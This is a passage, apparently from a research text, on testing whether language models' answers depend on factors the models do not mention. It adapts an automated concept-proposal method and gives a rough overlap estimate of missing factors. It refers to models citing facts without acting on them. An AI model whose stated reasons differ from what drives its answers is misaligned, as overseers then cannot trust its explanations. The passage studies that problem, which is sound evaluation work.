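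Automated proposals need some adaptation for omission tests. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) sorts a task's inputs into groups of similar examples and shows a few from each group to a language model, which suggests concepts that might influence the model under test. A program then creates pairs of inputs for each concept and corrects the results for the number of concepts tested. Because the goal is to find biases that a model doesn't mention, the method discards concepts that the model often cites in its answers. An omission test should keep them, because a model can mention a fact without acting on it, as the medication models often did. Someone would also have to work out how each proposed change should affect the answer, as they would for an unlisted change found by an adversarial search.

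Comparing two sources gives a rough estimate of how many factors are still missing. Suppose written rules supply 20 factors, an incident log supplies 15, and 10 appear in both. The rules cover two thirds of the factors in the log. If they also cover two thirds of all relevant factors, there are about 30 in total, and five are on neither list. The real number is probably higher, because this calculation assumes that the sources are independent, and factors that rule-writers overlook may also go unrecorded after an incident.
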